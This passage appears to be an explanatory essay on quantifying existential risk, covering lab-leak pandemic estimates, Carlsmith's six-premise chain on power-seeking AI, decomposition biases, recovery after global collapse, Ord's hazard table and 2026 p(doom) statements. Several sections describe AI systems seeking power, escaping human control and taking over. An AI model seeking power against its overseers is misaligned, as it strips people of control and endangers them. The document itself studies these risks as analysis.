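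*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) supported the pause with a two-step calculation. American records showed four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at high-containment laboratories, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Models of influenza gave an infected worker a 5% to 60% chance of starting an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year. The paper puts the death toll at between 2 million and 1.4 billion, although the inputs it lists multiply to between 17 million and 1.6 billion.

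They listed reasons why the probability might be too high, including the extra precautions at many of these laboratories and the possibility that a virus adapted to ferrets would not spread among people. The probability might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, while the count of four infections excluded them.

Fouchier's reply, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), kept the two steps but adjusted both for conditions in his own laboratory. None of the four infections had involved a virus, so he used a rate of less than one in 70,000 worker-years. For a laboratory with ten workers, that is less than 0.014% a year. He then applied six further reductions.

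| Fouchier's change | Factor by which it lowers the risk |
|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, per worker | 14 |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 |
| Quarantine | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well in people | 2 |
| **All changes together** | **about 40 million** |

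The result was less than one escape with onward transmission every 33 billion years. On a logarithmic scale, the two factors of 100 account for more than half of the gap between the estimates. Fouchier based the first on studies of vaccines and drugs, and the second on cutting a worker's contacts from about a hundred people to one at most. He assumed the factor of 10 for cabinets and training, and considered it conservative.

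Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, objected to nearly every step of the calculation. Even with no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could be as high as 0.15% by the rule of three, almost their original figure. Viral infections had also occurred at high-containment laboratories in several other countries. Many of the workers in the American records already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so reducing the rate again for these counts their benefit twice. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the factors for cabinets and quarantine arbitrary, and thought that vaccines and drugs together would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, rather than a hundred.

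Lipsitch and Inglesby's most damaging point is that the safeguards can fail together. Drugs and quarantine do not help if nobody notices the infection. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of containment because they thought it was harmless, so the original laboratory's precautions could not protect people elsewhere. Suppose one infection in a hundred goes unnoticed and gets neither of Fouchier's hundredfold reductions. The estimated risk then rises about a hundredfold, even with all his other inputs unchanged. This is a strong reason not to believe Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years, though it does not show that Lipsitch and Inglesby's own number is right, and they agree that an assessment should assign somewhat lower risk to better-equipped laboratories.

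Later work gives estimates much closer to theirs. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance of a pandemic from accidents in all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover the rest of the world, which gave 0.016% to 0.8% a year. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* reports that 14 laboratories were working in 2017 on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals. If each had the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, the total would be 0.14% to 1.4% a year. All these figures are for pandemics, and few pandemics would threaten humanity's survival.

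### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, contains the best-known chain of steps for a hazard with no precedent. Power-seeking here means that an AI system gains and keeps control of resources or people in ways its designers did not intend. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming in each case that the earlier premises were true.

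| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid seeking power are much harder to build than ones that seek it but still seem attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
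| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI could not explain this increase by itself. The product is 7.9% with the first premise at 100% and the rest unchanged, and only 9.9% with the first two at 100%. To get past 10%, at least one of the later premises must also become more likely, and those concern whether people can control the systems they build.

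With a table like this, critics can point to the specific estimate they reject. Someone who thinks it will be easy to build systems that do not seek power can lower the third number, and someone who thinks humanity would recover control after a disaster can lower the fifth. But none of the six numbers comes from a count of past events, so the final figure is still a personal judgement.

### Do long chains make catastrophe look unlikely?

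Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who considers catastrophe from AI very likely, argues that people can make almost anything seem improbable by dividing it into enough stages. He calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example dates from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance of getting through each, which multiplies to about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination the following year.

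One upset is weak evidence against a 2% forecast, but the forecast's arithmetic ignores that a candidate who passes one stage is more likely to pass the next. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong and a 90% chance of being weak, and that a strong candidate passes each stage with 95% probability and a weak one with 45%. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%, but a candidate who has passed five stages is probably strong and has an 86% chance of passing the sixth. The probability of passing all six is 8.1%, about five times the 1.6% obtained by multiplying six 50% chances together.

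The same reasoning applies to Carlsmith's fifth premise. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people are probably worse at controlling them than one would have guessed in 2021. A forecaster has to imagine being in that world before giving a number, which is hard. Yudkowsky adds that people hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%, so every extra stage lowers the product, even when that stage is nearly certain.

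Defenders of decomposition can reply that people make the opposite mistake when they don't divide a story into parts. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked two groups of professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The second group gave the higher probability, although the longer story cannot be more likely than one part of it. A detailed account of an AI takeover could seem too plausible for the same reason, and asking about each step is one way to correct for that.

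The direction of the bias also depends on which outcome the analyst divides into steps. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, argues in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that many things have to go right for humanity to survive advanced AI. If survival needs five things and each has a 70% chance, the chance of survival is only 17%. With accurate conditional probabilities, a chain of steps to survival and a chain of steps to catastrophe would agree, so if they disagree, some of the inputs are wrong. An analyst can check for this by estimating the total directly, or by merging steps as Hellman did, and seeing whether the answer changes.

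Missing routes are a simpler problem, because adding a branch to an "or" gate can never lower the total. Carlsmith's chain leaves out catastrophes after 2070 and those in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. His 5% therefore covers only part of the existential risk from AI, although readers can easily mistake it for the total.

### Multiplying uncertain numbers

The inputs to a chain are usually uncertain, and replacing each with a single best guess can change the answer. Suppose a disaster requires two failures. For each, the analyst thinks there is a 90% chance that the probability is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. The average for each failure is then (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 50%), or 5.9%, compared with a best guess of 1%.

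| What the analyst does | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Multiplies the two most likely values | 0.01% |
| Multiplies the two averages | 0.35% |
| Assumes both values are 1% or both are 50% | 2.5% |

The most likely values leave out the small chance that a failure is common, and that chance contributes most of the risk. Multiplying averages solves this only if the two uncertainties are unrelated. If both depend on the same unknown fact, such as how careless an organisation is, the bad cases occur together and the answer is seven times higher again.

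Multiplying single numbers can therefore be valid. If the inputs are independent, the product of their averages is exactly the average of their products, so a full simulation would give the same mean. The simulation would also show the spread of possible answers. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, the mean is about twice the median because a few combinations of inputs give very high risks. Reporting only the median would have left out much of the risk.

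### Models of AI risk

Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can yet do this for general-purpose AI, which people use for many tasks and whose errors can be hard to spot. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues therefore conclude that fault trees are a poor fit for AI unless analysts adapt them considerably. Most studies of catastrophic AI risk still describe scenarios without giving probabilities. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, and there is no consensus on what it would be.

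Jackson and colleagues compare two proposals. In one, analysts write out scenarios, such as a cyberattack carried out with AI, and estimate the likelihood and harm of each. In the other, they use Bayesian networks to help set limits on acceptable risk. A network can represent an attack whose later stages depend on earlier ones, and analysts can update it when they get new test results or when incidents occur. But large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply well-calibrated numbers for them. Under a separate framework, assessors report bands of risk instead of single probabilities and must record their assumptions.

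Researchers can also use a decomposition to find which future events would be most informative. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three skilled forecasters about what would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, which together form a simplified Bayesian network. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of the extinction risk. A question scored well if the forecasters expected the answer to move their estimates substantially, so a question about an alarming event scored badly if they thought the event almost impossible.

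The best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It scored more than twenty times as high as the best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. There were only eight forecasters, and some answered very quickly, so the exact ratio means little. Still, forecasters can check whether these events change their views in the way they predicted, which they could never do with extinction itself.

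## From a global catastrophe to extinction or permanent collapse

Hellman's model ends with a nuclear war, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's ends with a pandemic. To get from either one to an existential risk, an analyst needs a further factor, the chance that humanity never recovers:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(global catastrophe) × P(no recovery given global catastrophe)

This escalation factor can affect the estimate more than the chance of the catastrophe does. Hellman's figure of about 1% a year for a major nuclear war comes to 63% over a century. With an escalation factor of 0.1%, the existential risk from nuclear war is 0.06%, and with a factor of 10% it is 6.3%. Some analysts guess the factor. Millett and Snyder-Beattie, for example, assumed that one in ten biological attacks with more than five billion deaths would eventually lead to extinction.

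"No recovery" covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. A collapse can last for centuries and still be recoverable, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and recovery does not have to restore today's institutions. The formula misses existential catastrophes that do not begin with mass death, such as Greaves's example of a world dictatorship.

### Severity and the point of no return

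Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, relates the escalation factor to the severity of the event. If *S* is the severity and *T* is the lowest severity that counts as an existential catastrophe, the factor is:

P(*S* ≥ *T*)

Baum follows Beard and colleagues in setting *T* at the collapse of civilisation. Anyone who counts only permanent losses has to set *T* higher, since a collapse may be temporary. Estimating *S* also takes different research from estimating how often wars start, because *S* depends on how well the survivors cope.

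Nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Baum finds it very uncertain whether an asteroid impact would cause civilisation to collapse, and suggests treating any asteroid wider than 100 metres as a possible cause of global catastrophe. The invented figures below combine uncertainty about the severity of a nuclear war with uncertainty about the threshold.

| Share of humanity killed | Chance of this death toll | Chance that humanity then never recovers | Contribution to the factor |
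|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 50% | 0.50% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **0.95%** |

More than half of the total comes from the 1% of wars that kill nearly everyone. The average death toll is 24% of the population, so an analyst who considered only an average war would put the factor close to zero. An analyst who was sure that humanity could never recover from losing 90% of its population, but could recover from any smaller loss, would put it at 5%.

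### A rough figure from forecasts

One shortcut for estimating the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction is to divide a forecast of extinction by a forecast of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament described in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. If every extinction begins with a global catastrophe, these figures imply that the chance is about 30% for the experts and 11% for the superforecasters.

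A ratio of medians is only a rough guide, because the forecaster in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on the other. Suppose three people give catastrophe probabilities of 10%, 20% and 40%, and extinction probabilities of 5%, 1% and 2% respectively. The medians are 20% and 2%, a ratio of 10%, but the individual ratios are 50%, 5% and 5%. Asking each person for the conditional probability avoids this problem, as the forecasting site Metaculus does with paired questions.

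The ratio also averages over hazards that may differ greatly. If nuclear war and AI were equally likely to cause a global catastrophe, and extinction followed 1% of the nuclear wars and 50% of the AI catastrophes, the overall ratio would be about a quarter, which is too high for nuclear war and too low for AI. The tournament counted humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remained, so its extinction forecasts include some worlds where the survivors might recover and exclude permanent collapses that leave at least 5,000 people alive.

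### Hazards that could kill everyone directly

Some hazards might leave no survivors. An asteroid ten kilometres across, like the one that struck 66 million years ago, could kill everyone, although ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some researchers expect a few populations to survive. Vast lava flows that last for hundreds of thousands of years begin about once every 20 to 30 million years. A stellar explosion close enough to strip away much of the ozone layer happens about once every 250 to 500 million years. The most favoured theories rule out a physics experiment destroying the Earth, but if one did, the escalation factor would be 100%, so the only uncertainty is whether the accident could happen.

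Among hazards that people create, engineered organisms and advanced AI are the main candidates for causing extinction or permanent collapse. A pathogen with a long incubation period could infect most of humanity before anyone noticed. In 2024 a group of biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing life, because these might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. An AI system outside human control might alter the environment on a huge scale, whether or not people could survive the changes. It could also keep acting after the first disaster, so a remote island would offer less protection from it than from a war.

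ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural pandemic being the main cause of human extinction, and thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Volcanologists doubt that a single eruption could cause it. Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk from climate change very low, while Luke Kemp and colleagues argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases. The existential risk from all these hazards depends largely on what happens to the survivors.

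### Rodriguez's three cases

In 2020 Luisa Rodriguez used published research, interviews with experts and rough calculations to try to work out what would happen to the survivors of a global catastrophe. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, suggest she may have spent more time on the question than anyone else. She imagined that food, water, power and government systems had failed almost everywhere for more than six months, and asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation.

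| Killed at once | Survivors | Other damage | Her expectation for the following years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | At least tens of millions live on | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions live on | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, perhaps with biological weapons | Natural disasters reduce the survivors to tens of thousands | "Fairly unlikely" |

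She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 initial survivors, even if the climate and infrastructure are undamaged. In her forecast for the third case, the population falls to about that range, but by then the remaining people would have learned to feed themselves.

Rodriguez expects people to live at first on what is left in shops, warehouses and grain stores. These supplies would last billions of people a year at most, and she expects violent competition until the population is small enough that the supplies could last a decade or more. Survivors could use that time to learn to farm and fish. One to two billion people are probably subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow food.

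Rodriguez also considers European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, such as the Franklin expedition, which lost more than 100 men in the Arctic. Survivors of a modern collapse would have some advantages over these explorers, including libraries, knives, lighters and neighbours with useful skills. She found most of the techniques that could have saved the explorers in a popular survival handbook.

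A very small group of people might be enough to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez puts the minimum viable population, the smallest group with enough genetic diversity to last, at 100 to 1,000. A smaller group might still survive. She cites research that traces today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. If the 800,000 survivors in her third case were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another.

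Her confidence rests partly on a calculation about separate groups. If each of *k* groups independently has a probability *q* of dying out, the chance that they all die out is *q*^*k*. The table applies this to 800,000 survivors.

| Groups | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all die out |
|---|---|---|
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 0.03% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 0.02% |
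| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

For 80 groups, lowering *q* from 99% to 90% cuts the risk of extinction by a factor of about 2,000, and nobody can estimate *q* that precisely. The assumption of independence also matters, as it did for Fouchier's laboratory safeguards. If there is a 5% chance of a worldwide condition that kills every group, such as a nuclear winter that outlasts food supplies, the risk of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect everyone and that survivors everywhere might share the same shock and distrust, but she still considers independence reasonable for small, scattered groups.

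### Nuclear winter and past disasters

In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail for years. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Xia and colleagues that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects. Even five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive, close to the number in Rodriguez's first case, though in a much worse climate. If her analysis is right, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's one-in-ten estimate looks too high for direct extinction after a disaster of that size. But their estimate also includes slower routes to extinction, which she left out.

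The cooling and radiation would both be uneven. In the models Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so farming might continue in Australia and New Zealand. She calculates that lethal fallout might cover up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. She scaled this down from an older estimate for a war with four times the explosive power of today's American and Russian arsenals.

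*No Place to Hide?*, a review of seven kinds of hazard, found no region that could withstand them all. Australia did best, but it would still need international trade. David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, raised a related problem in response to Rodriguez. Some crops could grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter, but farmers generally plant them far from there, so people would have to keep moving goods over long distances.

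Past disasters offer some evidence that populations can recover from enormous losses. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and Europe regained its earlier population in about two centuries. The indigenous population of the Americas survived European diseases that killed about 90% of it, the same share as in Rodriguez's second case. Scientists once thought that the eruption of Toba, 74,000 years ago, had nearly wiped out humanity, but later evidence makes this unlikely. Some trains in Hiroshima were running again within days of the atomic bombing, which destroyed or damaged about 90% of the city's buildings.

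None of these places was cut off from a functioning world the way survivors of a global collapse would be. Hiroshima, for example, could get help from elsewhere in Japan. No recorded disaster has killed more than about a fifth of humanity. Individual societies have also taken much longer to recover. The city of Rome did not regain its ancient peak population until the 1930s.

### Would survivors rebuild?

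Wiblin and Harris report that Rodriguez thinks recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most, because survivors would know that advanced technology was possible and would have machines to copy. Natural hazards would probably not wipe them out before then. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for the risk of extinction from natural causes, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. That is 0.2% over 2,000 years and 3.4% over 30,000. Baum warns that the limit ignores the fragile systems modern people depend on, but this matters less for survivors who have already lost those systems.

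People in several parts of the world independently invented farming after the last ice age, which suggests that survivors of a catastrophe would invent it again. History is less helpful on whether they would industrialize again, because the Industrial Revolution happened once and then spread. Historians therefore cannot tell from its frequency whether it was likely to happen.

The survivors would also start with fewer natural resources. *Irrecoverable collapse*, an essay on an online forum, argues that people have already used up the easily reached fossil fuels that powered the first industrialisation. It mentions a suggestion that charcoal could replace coal, but leaves open whether that is feasible. If expensive energy kept output from growing faster than the population, people might never rise above subsistence. Extreme global warming could also make farming harder for many thousands of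 years. But survivors could reuse metal that earlier generations had mined.

Small populations can lose skills as well. Rodriguez cites Polynesian islanders who lost the ability to build boats and a group in Tasmania that apparently lost the ability to make fire. When few people learn a skill, perhaps none of them will become as good as the teacher. She expects the most useful knowledge, such as germ theory, to survive because so many people have it, but thinks some essential specialists would be gone after a loss of 99.99% of the population. *Population After a Catastrophe* adds that reading a manual for a hydroelectric plant does not give people the experience to run one.

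Estimates of how fast the population would regrow after a catastrophe differ widely. At 2.2% a year, the fastest rate recorded for the whole world, a population grows tenfold in about a century. Rodriguez thinks tenfold growth would take about 240 years at the pace of earlier farming societies, but this requires growth of almost 1% a year. *Population After a Catastrophe* uses growth rates from the years 1000 to 1500 and finds that going from one billion people to eight billion would take about 2,000 years.

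It also argues that the population would probably never return to its present size, because survivors used to small families would not suddenly want five children, and birth rates would fall again as living standards improved. Spears and Geruso (2023), in *With a Whimper*, warn that a small population is vulnerable to threats that a larger one could withstand. In *Is existential risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden argue more generally that analysts should not assume recovery, because it depends on how many children people choose to have.

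One possible reply is that families who want many children will make up a growing share of the population. *Population After a Catastrophe* counters that children do not always share their parents' preferences. According to the paper, however, a return to pre-industrial conditions would probably raise birth rates, which would make extinction less likely but would not restore industry.

Preparation before a catastrophe can change the chance of recovery. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), which models repeated collapses and recoveries, proposes stores of essential knowledge to help survivors rebuild. It also considers seed banks such as the one in Svalbard, which holds more than a million samples. An escalation factor estimated for today's world could therefore be too high for a better prepared world, or too low for a worse prepared one.

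### One disaster after another

Optimists expect survivors to have more than enough of almost everything they need. One commenter on Rodriguez's essay thinks even she is too pessimistic about a pandemic that kills half of humanity. The commenter argues that survivors could keep the best half of the farms, oil wells and power plants, and that plenty of workers could move into basic food and energy because these make up perhaps 5% of the world economy. Denkenberger replied that frightened workers might stay home, leaving intact power plants of little use. If people also stopped cooperating in groups of more than about a hundred, they might have to hunt and gather, and could wipe out the plants and animals they relied on. Denkenberger does not expect extinction even after a severe loss of sunlight, but calls it "a non-negligible probability".

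The risk of a second catastrophe is harder to dismiss. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that several stresses probably reinforced one another in some of the great mass extinctions. Volcanic eruptions, for example, had already strained the environment when the asteroid struck 66 million years ago. A world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid, though he thinks even a combination of disasters would be unlikely to kill everyone. Another commenter on Rodriguez's essay suggests that survivors might regain access to nuclear or biological weapons before rebuilding governments and treaties. A partial collapse could then be more dangerous than a complete one, because more weapons would still work.

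Rodriguez considers fighting among the survivors but not a separate second catastrophe or centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. The two sides therefore disagree partly because they have different periods in mind. Suppose a collapsed world has a 5% chance each century of being destroyed by a further disaster. If recovery takes two centuries, the total risk is about 10%, and if it takes twenty, the risk is 64%. Someone could agree with Rodriguez about the first generation and still think humanity would probably not recover.

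In his chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, Haydn Belfield considers both extinction after a collapse and a permanent collapse unlikely, but does not rule them out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world. If those systems were permanently oppressive, a model that tracked only population and technology would classify the world as recovered, even though humanity would have lost most of its prospects.

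## Individual estimates and the lists that collect them

The best-known estimates of total existential risk are personal judgements. Their authors reviewed the hazards, weighed them informally and chose a number, without a model that readers could check step by step.

In *The End of the World* (1996), John Leslie, a philosopher who helped develop the doomsday argument, put the chance of human extinction within five centuries at about 30%. He had surveyed hazards ranging from disease to physics experiments, and he thought the doomsday argument was a reason to take all of them more seriously. If the risk is the same every century, his estimate is equivalent to 6.9% per century.

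The astrophysicist Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century in *Our Final Century* (2003), largely because biotechnology was putting great destructive power within reach of small groups. His figure includes collapses from which people would recover, so it is not an estimate of existential risk. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He set no time limit and described this as his subjective opinion.

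The economist Nicholas Stern needed an extinction rate to decide how much weight to give the welfare of future people. The Stern Review, his 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, gives their welfare the same weight as that of people alive today, apart from a small reduction for the chance that they will not exist. Stern assumed a 0.1% annual chance of extinction, or 9.5% over a century, so a benefit a hundred years away keeps 90.5% of its weight. At 1% a year, it would keep only 37%.

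Stern's team chose an extinction risk of 0.1% a year as a reasonable assumption and admitted that it looked high. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving the past 200,000 years would have been about 1 in 10^87, so the figure makes sense only if most of the danger is new. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation nevertheless used the equivalent risk over a century, 9.5%, to claim that an average American was more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

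### Ord's table

In *The Precipice*, Ord gave a separate estimate for each hazard, covering the hundred years from 2020.

| Hazard | Chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen hazards created by people | 1 in 30 |
| Other hazards created by people | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
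| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** |

To check the total, multiply the chances of avoiding each catastrophe and subtract the result from 1. The first seven rows are enough:

1 − (0.9 × 0.967² × 0.98 × 0.999³) ≈ 17.8%

That is 1 in 5.6, close to Ord's 1 in 6. Even if the hazards are not independent, the total must be between 10%, the largest entry, and 19%, the sum of the entries. AI contributes more than half of that sum, and without it the total would be 8.7%.

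The evidence behind the rows varies greatly. Ord could draw on geological and astronomical records for the natural hazards. For AI, he started from a roughly even chance that systems able to outperform people at almost every task would arrive within the century. His 1 in 10 estimate therefore implies about a 20% chance of catastrophe if they arrive. Someone who kept that 20% but thought such systems were certain to arrive would double the entry for AI and get a total of 27%.

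Ord warned that the entries in his table cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction. He also warned that the numbers show orders of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". If only the AI entry were wrong by up to that factor, the total would be between 12% and 36%. The same error for nuclear war would change the total by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

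Ord also allowed for future efforts to reduce the risks. He expected humanity to take the hazards more seriously as they grew, and said his estimates would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. Beard and colleagues generally do assume business as usual, so someone who estimated 1 in 6 under that assumption would be more optimistic about the underlying dangers than Ord.

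Michael Aird, who admires the book, thought a factor of three sounded too precise and argued in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) that even the order of magnitude may be uncertain after years of study. One commenter suggested that the factor describes rounding, because a number rounded to the nearest power of ten can be wrong by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. Rounding to powers of ten cannot explain entries such as 1 in 30 and 1 in 50.

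Aird had more trouble with the label "unaligned AI". Ord mainly discusses a system that seizes control of the future, but he also mentions a gradual transfer of power to AI and people deliberately misusing AI. Aird could not tell whether the 1 in 10 covers these other routes. If it does not, and no other row includes them, the total is too low. Aird was also surprised by the row for other hazards created by people, which combines dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Ord rates this group as twenty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe.

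### Ord's 2024 review

In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he saw many changes but no clear direction.

Emissions were heading well below the worst of the standard scenarios. Climate scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubled, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which made the extreme cases less likely. Ord pointed out that lower emissions reduced the danger, while the narrower range showed that it had been smaller all along.

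On nuclear war, he cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and the loss of a donor that had supplied about 45% of the money for work to reduce the risk. One reason for his original estimate of 1 in 1,000 was that scientists knew of no way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction, but he now expected the arsenals to grow.

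Covid exposed weak institutions but also showed that researchers could develop vaccines within a year, when the previous record was ten. For AI, he welcomed new interest from governments and worried about the race between large companies. He was somewhat reassured that language models were not inherently agents (systems that pursue goals through their own actions), though he expected people to build agents from them. There is now less reason for that reassurance. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes "breathtaking leaps in autonomy" over the previous year.

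Ord repeated his old figures for the four hazards. He explained that he had rounded them, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none of the risks had changed that much. The risk of nuclear war could therefore double without changing its entry. A doubling of the AI risk would matter much more, since it would add about nine percentage points to the total.

### The p(doom) statements of September 2026

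Ord defined his event and period in print, but many of the best-known probabilities for AI come from interviews and social media posts, and other people often change the definition when they repeat them.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, agreed that AI could kill all humans. He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). GDN Online reported that he also called the risk from existing models low and did not describe how the deaths would happen.

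Hubinger had specified the event, the period and whose opinion it was, but later accounts soon changed the last two. In a PBS interview carried by TPT, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar paraphrased the post as "We think", presenting one person's estimate as a shared one. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gave the deadline as 2030, perhaps by confusing Hubinger's period, the next decade, with Coxon's, the end of the decade. This shortened the period from ten years to about four, so a total risk of 10% would require an annual risk of about 2.6% instead of about 1%.

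Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, usually gives a range of 10% to 20%. Axios describes this as the chance that AI causes human extinction, and Fortune (2026) as the chance that it does so within three decades. AISafety.info's *Experts are highly concerned* says that Hinton himself puts the risk above 50% but gives the lower range because others disagree. In August 2026 he told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

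The figure from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has changed meaning most often. *Experts are highly concerned* quotes him as giving a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The quote probably comes from a 2023 episode of The Logan Bartlett Show, *Dario Amodei’s (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030*, which has a segment on the probability of AI catastrophe. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom) two years later, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

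Neither statement mentions extinction, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) combined Amodei's earlier range with Elon Musk's estimate of up to 20% and described the result as the chance that AI "wipes away our species". An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic CEO Warns of Existential AI Risks and Imminent Superhuman Capabilities* (2026) gives another version.

| Date | Source | Figure | Event |
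|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| June 2025 | Axios | 10–20% | AI "wipes away our species" |
| September 2025 | Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" |
| February 2026 | OECD | 10–25% | Catastrophic harm, "if not properly regulated" |
| August 2026 | Fortune | 25% | The future, explained as "our existence", goes "really, really badly" |
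| September 2026 | Scribner | 10–25% | "A catastrophic outcome" |

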